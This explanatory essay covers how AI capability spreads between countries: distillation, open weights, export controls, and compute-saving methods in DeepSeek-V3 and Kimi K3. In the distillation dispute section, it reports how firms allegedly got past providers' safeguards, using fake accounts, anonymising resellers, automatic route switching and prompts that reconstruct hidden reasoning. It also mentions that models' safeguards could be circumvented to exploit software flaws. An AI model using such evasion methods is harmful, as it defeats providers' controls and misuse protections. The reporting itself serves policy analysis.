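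In the vintage model, progress embodied in equipment reaches a country only inside a machine. Model weights let progress that depended on equipment arrive as a file. The file doesn't improve after delivery any more than a machine does, so a country that relies on other people's weights needs them to keep publishing. But unlike a machine, one file can serve every company in the country, because each can make its own copy.

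The speeds in this table are rough judgments based on a handful of dated cases.

| Route | What the receiver gets | Speed | Compute the receiver still needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published papers | A method | Months, including time to make it work | Everything for training |
| Open code | A working version of a method | Days, on the right chips | Everything for training |
| Researchers changing jobs | Methods and unwritten know-how | Months | Everything for training |
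| Independent rediscovery | A method | Months to years | Experiments, then training |
| Distillation | Some abilities of a finished model | Weeks to months | A decent starting model, and enough to adapt it |
| Open weights | A finished model | Days | Enough to run it |
| Theft | A method or a finished model | Unpredictable | Depends on what the thief took |

### Papers, code and people

Published methods can cross borders within a year. Muon took less than that to get from the NanoGPT speedrun into Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5.

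The Chinese start-up 01.AI shows how a model's design can spread to another country without the compute used to train it. In November 2023, when the company was eight months old, its model topped a ranking of open models. Some of the model's technology came from LLaMA, an open model by Meta. 01.AI's founder, Lee Kai-Fu, said the company had trained the model from scratch on its own data, according to *China’s rush to dominate AI comes with a twist* in The Straits Times. If so, 01.AI avoided the work of designing a model but still had to pay for the training. Other Chinese companies at the time adapted Western models that were already trained, so they avoided most of the training as well as the design work.

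The main direction in which open models spread has since changed. When OpenAI blocked access from China in July 2024, Chinese programmers mostly turned to Meta's open models, according to Tobin's *China fuelling AI goals with state backing, open source, infra funding*. Within a year, DeepSeek and Alibaba were publishing open models that ranked among the best in the world. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) describes publishing weights and architectures as a strategy that suited companies close behind the leaders. It cost them revenue but won them trust and users around the world.

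The leading American companies mostly sell access to their models without releasing the weights, and they hide much of the reasoning their models write out before answering. Among the top developers, published methods therefore probably now flow more from China to the United States than the other way. That would make export controls on chips a poor guide to which country learns from the other, because American companies can run Chinese methods on far more hardware.

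Papers also leave out know-how, such as which experiments failed and how to keep a training run going when some of its thousands of chips break down. Researchers take this know-how with them when they change jobs, which fits Keller's finding that the benefit of foreign research fades with distance. US law covers some of these transfers. According to Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, releasing controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States counts as exporting it to that person's home country (a "deemed export"). The rule applies only to controlled technology, so it doesn't stop researchers from taking home ordinary skill in training models.

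Rediscovery is hard to tell apart from copying. DeepSeek's R1 matched OpenAI's o1 four months after o1 appeared, although OpenAI had not published its method. Competitors could learn from the announcement alone that training a model to reason step by step worked. But US agencies date DeepSeek's distillation of American models to late 2024, while it was preparing R1, so copying may also have contributed to the quick match.

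Theft can transfer a method or a whole model. In 2024 the US Justice Department indicted a former Google engineer for stealing AI trade secrets and sharing them with two Chinese companies, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026).

### What open weights require

On July 16, 2026, the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, a model with 2.8 trillion weights, and planned to publish the weights by July 27, according to *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026), a study of countries that depend on foreign AI. On that schedule, people in other countries would be able to download the model within eleven days of its release.

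At one byte per weight, the model's file is 2.8 terabytes. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so running the model takes at least 35 of them. At the 2024 rental price of $3.44 per H100 per hour, that would cost about $120 an hour, or a little over $1 million a year. A university or a mid-sized company could afford that, but an individual could not, and a service with millions of users would need many more chips.

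### How distillation works

To distill a model, a developer sends it many questions, keeps the best answers, and trains another model to give similar ones. A Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents, in NDTV's *China Taps US AI Models To Train Homegrown Rivals*, includes an early example. In November 2024, two months after OpenAI introduced o1, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University reported selecting about 5,000 of o1's answers, translating them with a smaller OpenAI model, and assembling 10,750 training examples in two languages, which they used to further train Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B.

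The process has since become more automatic. In 2025, Alibaba researchers described using two OpenAI models to write training material in languages other than Chinese, refining and scoring the answers, and training smaller Qwen models on them. In 2026, researchers from Shanghai Jiao Tong University and Meituan, a food-delivery company, had an OpenAI model write plans for teams of AI agents working on programming problems, then used the plans to train a smaller model to organize such work.

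A former Alibaba engineer told Reuters that distillation appeals to companies short of compute because they can use the result of one expensive query repeatedly. The American model answers a hard question once, on American chips, and the Chinese developer can reuse the answer in every later training run. The developer still needs a capable model to start from. The Shanghai researchers used a 72-billion-weight model that Alibaba had already trained, and their 10,750 examples could not have produced such a model from scratch. Distillation therefore works well with open weights, which can provide the starting model.

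Buying answers from a model costs much less than training it. In February 2026, Anthropic reported that DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax had had more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models through over 24,000 fraudulent accounts, according to Just Security. That is about 670 exchanges per account, which a busy customer could easily reach. If the average answer was 2,000 tokens long and cost $15 per million tokens, all 16 million would have cost about $480,000.

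A model trained on another model's answers can learn from them only the skills they contain. In July 2026, British and American government institutes tested Kimi K3 on building working attacks from 41 known flaws in Chrome, Google's web browser. It scored 32.2%, against an average of 76.2% for the leading American models, although it did well on general tests. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests this is because Anthropic blocks advanced requests for help with cyberattacks, so a data set built from Claude's answers would contain few examples of this skill. The institutes had switched off such safeguards on the American models they tested.

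The result fits that explanation but doesn't prove it. Moonshot may have put less effort into cybersecurity, and Woodward and Rogoyski caution that the score is based on a single set of 41 tasks. But if the explanation is right, a company that refuses dangerous requests also keeps rivals from distilling the ability to fulfil them.

### The dispute over distillation

On September 8, 2026, the NSA, the FBI and the US cybersecurity agency CISA accused six Chinese companies of distilling American models on an industrial scale. The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* lists the allegations.

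| Company | Alleged target | Alleged period |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Claude, Gemini, GPT and Grok models | Since late 2024 |
| Moonshot AI | Millions of exchanges with Claude and GPT | From mid-2025 |
| Alibaba | Claude and GPT-5 | Late 2025 |
| MiniMax | Written-out reasoning and data for reinforcement learning | Not given |
| StepFun | Reasoning and coding ability | Late 2025 to early 2026 |
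| Z.AI | Billions of tokens from GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus | By mid-2026 |

According to the agencies, the companies opened fake accounts, sent requests through cloud providers and resellers that strip out identifying details, and switched automatically to another route when a provider blocked one. Some prompts asked a model to imagine and write out the reasoning behind an answer it had already given, to recover reasoning that the provider hides. Teams also bought premium subscriptions in bulk and shared them, as Broadband Breakfast's *China Hits Back at US Claims of 'Malicious' AI Distillation* (2026) reports.

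The agencies described distillation as "the core, not merely a supplement" of how these companies develop models. They wrote that the campaigns took place "likely with Chinese government awareness", which is a much weaker claim than that Beijing directed them. They also objected that DeepSeek's stated training cost of $5.6 million leaves out the data it got this way. At the prices assumed above, even all 16 million exchanges that Anthropic counted would add less than a tenth to that sum. The figure also leaves out the larger amount that American companies had spent to train the models that wrote the answers.

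China's commerce ministry called the U.S. accusations groundless. It described distillation as a neutral technique that American companies also use, some of them on Chinese models, and threatened countermeasures if Washington acted against Chinese companies, according to Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026). The foreign ministry attributed China's progress to self-reliance, according to The Straits Times' *China says US accusations of AI theft are ‘groundless’*.

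Distillation isn't illegal in itself, but OpenAI and Anthropic restrict customers from using their models' output to build competing ones. When US officials raised the matter at talks in Chengdu in July, Chinese officials said they were open to acting against intellectual-property theft but made no firm commitments. Chinese developers have since asked their regulator how to distinguish ordinary use of a foreign model from organized collection of its output.

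The two sides also disagree about how much distillation has helped. A US official told Reuters that Washington considers distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' operations called it one factor alongside advances in engineering, algorithms, data and model design. The number of answers a company collected doesn't measure how much they improved its models. To find out, a developer would have to train the same model with and without those answers and compare the results.

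A company can use distillation to catch up and then add its own research. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has said that China can "never get ahead" because it distills American models. That would follow if Chinese companies did nothing else, since distillation cannot give a model knowledge that its teacher lacks. The Shanghai researchers did warn that relying too heavily on distillation could stifle original work.

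American companies can detect and block accounts they suspect of distillation. The agencies also suggested that the companies secretly alter the answers they give to these accounts. The Next Web objects that ordinary customers who are wrongly suspected would get worse answers and have no way of knowing.

### American controls on weights and access

In January 2025 the AI Diffusion Rule, known mainly for its limits on chips, added a control on model weights. It covered closed models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, according to Faegre Drinker's *US Department of Commerce Issues Interim Final Rule*. Exporters needed a license to send such weights to any country. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) would normally approve exports to close allies and refuse the rest, and it did not restrict published weights, as The National Law Review explains. BIS has since rescinded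 this control along with most of the rule, Morrison Foerster notes. Even in force, the control would not have stopped anyone from downloading an open model or distilling a closed one.

The government went much further on June 12, 2026, when the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter requiring a license before any foreign person, including foreign employees in the United States, could use its Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), a US company had told officials that researchers could get around the models' safeguards and use the models to find and exploit unknown software flaws. Anthropic could not separate foreign from American users at short notice, so it switched the models off for everyone.

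On June 26 the Commerce Department exempted a list of organizations and their foreign employees, along with Anthropic's own foreign staff, from the export controls on Mythos 5 but not Fable 5 (Axios, *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos*, 2026). On June 30 it withdrew the controls on both models, so exporting them no longer requires a license (Fox Business, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*). Anthropic announced that Fable 5 would return worldwide the next day, DW reported.

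The letter's legal basis was doubtful. As with rented chips, BIS had long advised that using software remotely was not an export if no technology or source code was transferred. A customer with employees in Canada sued, arguing that the department had exceeded its powers. *Harvard Law Review* considers how distillation might help the government's case, since access begins to resemble a transfer of the model itself if a user can reconstruct much of its ability from its answers. But engineers can also recover source code from a finished program with effort, and the rules still don't treat giving the program to a foreigner in the United States as a deemed export.

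For other countries, the three weeks without the models mattered more than the legal question. Woodward and Rogoyski point out that businesses and governments in allied countries lost access without warning. They recommend open-weight models as a hedge, because nobody can switch off a downloaded copy. But they think this is politically riskier than people assume, since Chinese companies now lead in releasing such models.

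### China's draft controls

On October 16, 2026, China proposed export controls on 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI. The draft would ban exports of the core technology of large models trained on the most sensitive national data, of agents that serve national defense, and of some designs for stacked AI chips, according to Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026).

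Other models would need a license. The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026) reports that the draft covers weights and source code for models trained on "important data", meaning data relevant to national security, the economy and public safety. The model must also have at least 2 trillion weights, as Kimi K3 does, or rank among the world's top ten on measures such as performance and usage. Running a covered model on servers abroad would count as exporting it, though a Chinese company that owns the servers could qualify for an automatic license.

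The draft exempts technology already made public through open-source releases, and it would simplify procedures for other exports involving open-source AI, for example by licensing them automatically. Chinese companies could therefore keep publishing models, but a new release might involve a formality that the government could later turn into an obstacle.

The draft is not final, but one part already applies. Since October 16, companies have had to register before they sell or license any of the listed technologies abroad, or transfer control of them to a foreign owner. ChinaTalk found no such requirement in earlier revisions of the list, and suggests that officials want better data on what companies export before they decide which exports to license.

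### When withholding a model is worth the delay

Each of these controls closes some routes and leaves others open. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) models how this affects a developer deciding whether to publish the weights of an AI system that could help both attackers and defenders. If the developer withholds the weights, both sophisticated adversaries, such as foreign intelligence agencies, and defenders, such as the volunteers who maintain widely used software, look for a substitute. Routes to one include theft, distillation, independent development and a rival's open release.

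Each route succeeds at a constant rate, and the rates add up. If a group's total rate is *λ* per year, its average wait is 1/*λ* years. Commey's baseline assumes rates of 0.95 for the adversaries and 0.70 for the defenders, to represent adversaries who have more ways around a restriction. Suppose distillation contributes 0.5 of the adversaries' 0.95. Blocking it completely would leave 0.45 and lengthen their average wait from 1.05 years to about 2.2 years, so closing even the most important route would delay the adversaries but not stop them permanently.

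Publishing the weights helps a group only if it would otherwise still be waiting. The chance of that after *t* years is *e*<sup>−*λt*</sup>.

| Group | Average wait | Still waiting after one year | Still waiting after two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sophisticated adversaries | 1.05 years | 39% | 15% |
| Defenders | 1.43 years | 50% | 25% |
| Opportunistic attackers | Very long | Nearly all | Nearly all |

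On these numbers, withholding the model delays defenders more than the adversaries it is meant to stop. But publishing it helps opportunistic attackers most, because people with few resources are unlikely to find a substitute.

Delaying a model's publication is worthwhile when harm from opportunistic attackers, or harm that nobody can undo, outweighs the protection that defenders lose. Delay is also more valuable when adversaries would take a long time to find a substitute. In a simplified version of the mathematical model, publishing becomes the better choice once adversaries find substitutes faster than a threshold rate, although for some values of the other inputs no such threshold exists. Commey compared four policies, from keeping control of the AI model to publishing it with few safeguards, and each was best under some assumptions. How often each was best depended heavily on the ranges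 chosen for the inputs, so the results cannot determine the best policy for a real AI model until somebody measures those inputs.

One of the four policies gives selected defenders the model first and publishes it later. The US government tried something similar on June 26, when it let organizations that defend critical infrastructure use Mythos 5 while most foreign users still needed a license. In the model, this gives the defenders a head start only if they put their protection in place before the adversaries find a substitute and before publication. If they finish at a rate *μ* and publication comes after *τ* years, the probability is

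*μ* / (*μ* + *λ*) × (1 − *e*<sup>−(*μ*+*λ*)*τ*</sup>),

where *λ* is the adversaries' rate. With a six-month window and *λ* at 0.95, defenders who need three months on average succeed about 74% of the time. If they need a year on average, they succeed only 32% of the time.

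## Can a country short of compute keep improving its algorithms?

A country short of compute can keep improving its algorithms, because researchers developed many of today's methods with only a few chips. It will probably improve them more slowly than a country with plenty of compute, since testing new ideas takes compute and researchers increasingly have to test them on large models. A shortage also gives researchers a reason to look for methods that save compute. DeepSeek and Moonshot AI both built on other people's published methods and used chips much like those of their American rivals, so their achievements are weaker evidence than many observers think that this incentive makes up for a shortage of chips.

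### How much compute an invention takes

AI research relies unusually heavily on equipment. *Economic impacts of AI-augmented R&D* (Besiroglu, Emery-Xu and Thompson, 2022) estimates how much the performance of 151 image-recognition models published between 2012 and 2021 owed to compute and how much to the researchers' skill. It concludes that a company doing this kind of research in a competitive market would be about five times as capital-intensive as American science and engineering research generally, where equipment usually takes between 3% and 20% of the budget. A shortage of equipment should therefore slow AI research more than research in most other fields.

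Individual inventions can still require little compute. Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, listed 36 innovations that Meta used to train Llama 3 or DeepSeek used to train V3. For each one, he added up the compute used in the experiments of the paper that introduced it and noted how much hardware the researchers had.

| Innovation | Compute used in the experiments (FLOP) | Hardware, in H100s |
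|---|---|---|
| Byte-pair encoding (splits text into tokens) | 9 × 10<sup>18</sup> | 0.02 |
| Transformer | 4 × 10<sup>19</sup> | 0.09 |
| FlashAttention | 6 × 10<sup>20</sup> | 2.5 |
| ZeRO (spreads a model's training over many chips) | Negligible | 50 |

About half of the 36 innovations would still have been possible if a regulator had limited every research team to eight H100s, or to the total compute OpenAI used to train GPT-2. Nine took almost no arithmetic to develop, because they perform the same calculation more efficiently and researchers could check the result without training a whole model. Some of the nine still need many chips, as ZeRO did. Barnett concluded that US export controls are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress in rival countries.

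He also gave reasons why the estimates could be too low or too high. Papers report the experiments that worked, so the totals leave out failures and early exploration. They also leave out later studies that checked whether a method still worked on larger models. The list covers only methods that open developers used in the first stage of training, so it misses whatever OpenAI, Google and Anthropic keep secret. The estimates could be too high because researchers with fewer chips would plan smaller experiments and stop unpromising ones earlier.

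The missing tests on larger models matter most. One H100 at peak speed could repeat all the arithmetic in the original transformer experiments in about 11 hours. But as an earlier section explained, most of the transformer's value comes from its advantage at large scale, so a team with one chip could have invented it without learning how valuable it was. A country short of compute may therefore produce many promising ideas but be slow to learn which ones are worth using in its largest models.

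Experiments are also getting bigger. Among innovations that took a measurable amount of compute, the compute used grew 2.53× a year (95% interval 1.86× to 3.38×), and the hardware behind all of them grew 2.14× a year. If this growth continues, the median innovation in 2028 will come from a team with about 1,000 H100s. Large Chinese companies, unlike most universities, have far more than that. By the official count, China's national AI compute grew 2.46× in the year to September 2026, so the country as a whole has roughly kept pace.

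### Can more researchers make up for fewer chips?

China has many skilled AI researchers, so the effect of a chip shortage depends partly on whether they can do the work of the missing chips. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure this. They assumed that research effort *F* depends on research compute *K* and labor *L* according to

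*F* = (*γK*<sup>(*σ*−1)/*σ*</sup> + (1 − *γ*)*L*<sup>(*σ*−1)/*σ*</sup>)<sup>*σ*/(*σ*−1)</sup>.

Here *γ* sets how much weight compute carries, and *σ* is the elasticity of substitution between compute and labor. If *σ* is above 1, researchers can replace chips fairly easily, for example by designing experiments more carefully. If *σ* is close to zero, each researcher needs a roughly fixed amount of compute, and extra researchers add almost nothing without more of it.

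Whitfill and Wu inferred *σ* from the choices of four developers (OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek) between 2014 and 2024. A company that wants the most research for its money will buy more compute per employee when compute gets cheaper relative to wages, and *σ* can be calculated from the size of that increase. Their estimate was 2.58, so a 1% fall in the relative price of compute led companies to use about 2.6% more of it per employee.

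They then measured the compute input as the number of experiments a company could run near the scale of its largest models. This gave an estimate of −0.10, which is impossible in theory but statistically indistinguishable from zero. The table shows what each value would mean for a country with a tenth of another's compute and the same number of researchers, if compute and labor carry equal weight.

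| Elasticity | Research effort, relative to the country with more compute | Researchers needed to catch up |
|---|---|---|
| 2.58 | 46% | 2.5 times as many |
| Close to zero | 10% | No number is enough |

The estimates differ because compute became cheaper while large experiments became more expensive. Suppose a test near the scale of the largest model once took 1,000 units of compute at $1 each. Ten years later a unit costs one cent, but the largest models have grown so much that a test takes a million units. The test now costs $10,000 instead of $1,000, even though compute is a hundred times cheaper. As these costs changed, companies spent a growing share of their research money on compute. If total compute is what matters, they were switching to the input that had become cheaper. But if progress depends on large experiments, they were spending more on an input that had become more expensive,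 presumably because their researchers could not work without it.

The data are too weak to decide between these explanations. There are only 27 observations, one for each company and year. Whitfill and Wu had no figures for research compute, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute, based on a press report about OpenAI in 2024. That assumption holds the number of large experiments constant across years, which may have produced much of the near-zero result. The estimate of 2.58 is also doubtful. If total compute were the right measure, accounting for the size of training runs should not have changed the estimate, but it changed it completely.

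Whether a country with few chips can keep improving its algorithms may depend on the size of the models it wants to build. A laboratory that trains models a tenth the size of the leader's can test ideas at a tenth of the scale, so its researchers can keep working. If it wants to match the leader's largest models, it has to run experiments as large as the leader's.

### What happens when compute grows more slowly

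Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, worked out what follows if compute is the only limit on research. They used a standard economic model of how ideas build on one another:

d*A*/d*t* ∝ *A*<sup>1−*β*</sup>*E*<sup>*λ*</sup>.

If the compute used for experiments (*E*) grows at a steady rate, algorithmic efficiency (*A*) eventually grows at *λ*/*β* times that rate. Here *λ* measures how much additional experiments help, and *β* measures how much harder new ideas become to find as methods improve. Halving the growth rate of experiment compute therefore eventually halves the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency.

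At the rates used earlier, algorithms improve 3× a year while compute grows 5×, which makes *λ*/*β* about 0.68. A country whose compute grows only 2× a year would improve its algorithms about 1.6× a year. If its compute stopped growing, its algorithmic progress would gradually slow toward zero.

The equation also implies that long-run efficiency is proportional to *E*<sup>*λ*/*β*</sup>, so a country that permanently had a tenth of another's compute would end up with algorithms about a fifth as efficient. The tenfold gap in compute would become a nearly fifty-fold gap in effective compute. This assumes that each country has to invent everything itself. Chinese developers can read foreign papers and one another's, so the figure is an upper limit on their disadvantage.

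Whitfill and colleagues used their model to forecast how long a software task an AI agent can complete. OpenAI's planned spending growth slows after about 2028, which in the model delays month-long tasks at a 50% success rate from 2029 to 2033. At an 80% success rate, the delay is seven years. Whitfill and colleagues tested part of the model on two families of open models and found that task length rose with training compute roughly as they had assumed. They did not test whether experiments limit the discovery of algorithms, which they took as given because it is plausible and simplifies the mathematics. When they added researchers to the equation, growth in the research workforce partly offset the slower growth in compute.

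### Why scarcity might encourage invention

The British economist John Hicks argued in *The Theory of Wages* (1932) that when an input becomes expensive, inventors look for ways to use less of it. Economists call this induced innovation. Later critics objected that a company gains just as much from saving a dollar on a cheap input as on an expensive one. The argument therefore holds only if savings on the expensive input are more valuable or easier to find.

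Daron Acemoglu supplied a fuller theory in *Directed Technical Change* (2002). Scarcity has two opposite effects in his model. Goods that need a scarce input are expensive, so an invention that stretches that input earns more. But the input's owners are a smaller market, so the invention has fewer uses. The price effect is stronger when producers cannot easily substitute other inputs for the scarce one. In a simple version with compute *C* and labor *L*, inventors end up improving the two according to

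*A<sub>C</sub>* / *A<sub>L</sub>* ∝ (*C* / *L*)<sup>*σ*−1</sup>,

where *σ* now describes how easily compute and labor replace each other in producing AI, instead of in research. Suppose a country has a quarter of the compute per worker. If *σ* is 0.5, its inventors make compute twice as productive relative to labor as they would have otherwise. If *σ* is 1.5, they make it half as productive and concentrate on getting more from workers.

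Even in the favorable case, using a quarter of the compute twice as productively gives only half as much effective compute. In this model, induced innovation can reduce the harm from a shortage, but it never leaves a country better off than it would be without one.

Companies with many chips also have a strong reason to save compute, because the same percentage saving is worth more to them. A small laboratory may need the saving more urgently, but a large company can justify spending far more to find it.

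### DeepSeek-V3

DeepSeek's V3, released in December 2024, is the best-known example of a company getting more out of limited compute. DeepSeek reported that it trained the model on 2,048 H800s for about two months, a total of 2.788 million chip-hours. At an assumed rental price of $2 per chip-hour, that is the $5.6 million training cost mentioned in the previous section. The company said this figure excluded earlier research and experiments, the work that a chip shortage is supposed to slow.

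V3 combined several ways to save compute. It is a mixture-of-experts model with 671 billion weights, of which it uses about 37 billion for each token. Multi-head latent attention, which DeepSeek had introduced in its previous model, compresses the data that the model stores about the text it has already processed. DeepSeek also did most of the arithmetic with 8-bit numbers instead of the usual 16-bit ones, and trained the model to predict more than one token at a time.

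To make up for the H800's slow connections, DeepSeek's engineers set aside 20 of the 132 processing units on each chip to manage the traffic between chips. This technique fits Hicks's argument particularly well, because a company with H100s had less need for it.

Most of the methods in V3 came from outside DeepSeek. Barnett counted 17 innovations in the model, of which DeepSeek had developed five, and he warned that even five may overstate its share because developers tend to cite their own work. Tencent's Hunyuan-Large, released in November 2024, also relied on outside methods. Gupta, Walker and Reddie (2024) found in *Whack-a-Chip* that Tencent had trained it on the slower H20 with the help of efficient software. But the main tools were Microsoft's DeepSpeed program and a 16-bit number format from Google, both created by American researchers who faced no export controls.

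On many tests, V3 performed about as well as Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta had released five months earlier.

| | DeepSeek-V3 | Llama 3.1 405B |
|---|---|---|
| Released | December 2024 | July 2024 |
| Chip-hours | 2.8 million (H800) | 30.8 million (H100) |
| Weights used for each token | 37 billion | 405 billion |
| Training text | 14.8 trillion tokens | about 15.6 trillion tokens |
| Approximate training compute (6*ND*) | 3.3 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP | 3.8 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP |

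DeepSeek used an eleventh of the chip-hours of the H100 run. Its H800s have the same peak speed as H100s, and it also did about an eleventh of the arithmetic. The chips therefore worked at about the same rate in both runs, and nearly all the saving in chip-hours came from doing less arithmetic.

Much of that difference came from a design choice. Meta used a dense model, in which every token passes through all the weights, because it expected training to be more stable. Tian and colleagues at Ant Group predicted that a mixture-of-experts design could reduce the training compute needed by more than 7×, even at a much smaller scale than V3's, so the switch alone could explain most of the elevenfold gap. Google had published research on mixture-of-experts designs years earlier, and Meta could have used one.

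DeepSeek also had five more months of published research to draw on, worth about 1.6× at the usual rate of 3× a year. US agencies accuse it of distilling American models. Measuring how much DeepSeek's own ideas contributed would require training both designs on the same text and adding the other changes one at a time.

### Kimi K3

Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 is a larger model with more new methods of its own. The company's paper *Kimi K3* (2026) claims that changes to the design, data and training made the model about 2.5 times as efficient to scale up as Kimi K2. This means 2.5 times as much improvement for a given amount of compute, according to *Kimi K3 reveals how a giant frontier AI model works*.

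One change is to the model's attention. Ordinary attention compares each token with every earlier one, so a text twice as long takes four times the computation. Kimi Delta Attention instead updates a fixed-size summary with each new token, so the computation only doubles. A summary can lose details, and according to *Deconstructing the Kimi K3 Report* (2026), Moonshot used the new method in 69 of the model's 93 layers and kept attention to the whole text in the other 24.

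Another change, called Attention Residuals, lets later layers use the outputs of earlier ones. Giving every layer access to all the others would have sent too much data between chips, so Moonshot grouped the layers into blocks of 12 and gave each layer access only to the earlier blocks. Communication between chips also limited the mixture-of-experts part of the model, which picks 16 of 896 experts for each token. Moonshot halved the length of the list of numbers it sends to each expert, so it could use more experts over the same connections.

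Other researchers have tested some of these ideas. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) reports that Kimi Delta Attention had lower loss and better mathematics scores than a similar method in models of 5 to 15 billion weights, and that the developers adopted it. *Linear Attention Architectures* (2026) reports that a model mixing Kimi Delta Attention with ordinary attention had the lowest loss in a small comparison.

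*Delta Attention Residuals* (2026) reports that a model with 8 billion weights performed worse with Attention Residuals than without it. That test was short and the paper promotes a competing method, but no independent test has confirmed Moonshot's 2.5× figure.

Moonshot also cut the cost of running its models with a system called Mooncake. It uses separate groups of chips to read prompts and write answers, and it stores work on text the model has already read so that it can be reused. Coding assistants send the same files repeatedly, and Moonshot says it can reuse stored work for more than 90% of the input in coding tasks. It charges $0.30 per million tokens for reused input and $3 for the rest, so at a 90% reuse rate the average input price is $0.57 per million tokens. Anika Somaia, who works at Google DeepMind, attributes the system directly to a lack of chips, according to The Decoder's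 *Just like Deepseek, China's Kimi K3 is forcing Western AI labs*.

Chinese laboratories also save compute by building on one another's experiments. Moonshot's Kimi K3 uses DeepSeek's latent attention, and genaiassembling's *Dissecting the Kimi K3 Technical Report* traces its method for balancing work among experts to DeepSeek's V3. DeepSeek had found that it could adjust the balance in small fixed steps. Moonshot built on that idea without repeating the research, and calculated the right adjustment directly. If several companies with few chips each publish what they learn, the shortage slows the country less than it would slow any one of them working alone.

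### Did the shortage cause the savings?

K3 came out a year after K2, so a 2.5× gain matches the average rate of progress in Tadepalli's pooled estimate and is slightly below the usual 3×. Amodei similarly considered V3 an expected result of costs that were already falling. Neither model is evidence that scarcity made Chinese research faster than research elsewhere. But Moonshot kept up with the average despite having far fewer chips than the leading American companies, so the shortage slowed it less than one would predict from compute alone.

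American companies probably find similar savings and don't publish them. According to The Decoder, the testing firm Artificial Analysis put the average cost of a task at $0.94 for K3, $1.04 for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and $1.80 for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8. Moonshot itself said Sol was the stronger model overall, and Sol cost only about a tenth more to use. Prices include profit margins and are a poor measure of training efficiency, but these prices are not evidence that the company with fewer chips was much more efficient.

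The Chinese companies also had better access to good chips than the export controls might suggest. DeepSeek legally bought H800s, which matched the H100 in arithmetic speed. Gupta and colleagues found that Tencent had used A100s for another model. Moonshot trains on rented chips and prefers foreign suppliers, a person familiar with the company told Reuters, as reported in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*. In July 2026 Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, suggested that Moonshot had evaded the controls, according to TechCentral.ie's *US v China*. The Commerce Department is investigating, and nobody has published proof. If Moonshot did get restricted chips, K3 is weaker evidence of what a country can achieve without them.

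### Did Chinese research change direction?

Individual models cannot show whether a whole country's research has shifted. In *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem*, Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues (2026) found that China's contributions to research on saving compute rose relative to America's after the first major chip controls, as induced innovation predicts. They searched the titles and abstracts of AI papers posted between 2022 and 2025 for topics such as compressing models, training with less memory or running models on phones. For each quarter, they counted contributions by authors in the two countries and compared the difference with that in the third quarter of 2022, just before the controls.

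But the counts are totals, and China's output of AI papers was growing quickly in general, so the counts could have risen even if the share of papers about efficiency stayed constant. The data also begin only three quarters before the controls, too short a period to establish an earlier trend. Several of the search terms, such as "quantization" and "LoRA" (a way to adapt a trained model with little compute), became popular everywhere once large language models spread. Comparing China with the United States removes only the part of that growth common to both countries.

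Jin and colleagues also studied GitHub, a code-sharing website, in the weeks around four American policy announcements. They counted how often people copied projects related to language models to work on. Copies by developers they associated with China rose by 0.143 per project per week, compared with 0.012 for developers they associated with the United States.

The country was identified by the time of day, and the hours assigned to China cover 18 of every 24, so the Chinese group must include many people elsewhere. DeepSeek's release of V3, less than four weeks after the last of the four announcements, could also have attracted Chinese programmers by itself. Copying a project is a sign of interest in open AI, but it may not lead to a new algorithm. These results fit the idea that controls redirected Chinese research, but growing interest in language models would produce much the same pattern.

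### What Moonshot expects without foreign chips

The rule on remote access that took effect in November 2026 may provide a better test, because it targets the chips that some Chinese developers depend on most. Moonshot usually releases a major model every six months, with K2 in July 2025, K2.5 in January 2026 and K3 in July 2026. According to The Business Times, the company expects that interval to grow to 12 months or more if it loses all access to foreign compute, and a person familiar with its operations said that chips available in China could not fill the gap and thought that the next flagship, K4, might not appear until around mid-2027.

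These are estimates from an unnamed source, and the cutoff may not be complete. Moonshot is looking for compute in Europe and plans to approach Chinese chipmakers. The slowdown would also affect the training of large models more directly than the search for new methods. After releasing K3, Moonshot published the weights of K3.1 Pro on November 4, with modified attention in 24 of its layers (Raschka, 2026, *Kimi K3 Architecture Notes*). Improving an existing model in this way takes much less compute than training a flagship from scratch.

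Paul Triolo, a consultant quoted in VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026), said that Moonshot and Alibaba rely more on foreign data centers than developers that combine Nvidia and domestic chips do. He called 2027 a critical year for finding out whether Chinese chips can sustain long training runs. According to The Straits Times' *US chip restrictions cast shadow over Chinese AI labs*, executives at Tencent and Alibaba expect Chinese laboratories to depend increasingly on domestic chips, which would push some of the country's research toward making those chips work well.

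Z.AI has been short of chips and has looked for ways around the shortage. It planned to release GLM-5.5, a model with roughly 3 trillion weights, in November 2026. A person familiar with the work told Reuters that American defenses against distillation had held it up and that the new rule could delay it until early 2027 or later. In the meantime, the company released GLM-5.4, which it built on an existing model with 750 billion weights. Z.AI says that a new design lets it match models three to four times as large. If independent tests confirm that, the company will have made up for a large amount of compute with a better method, at least until a developer with more chips uses the same design in a larger model.

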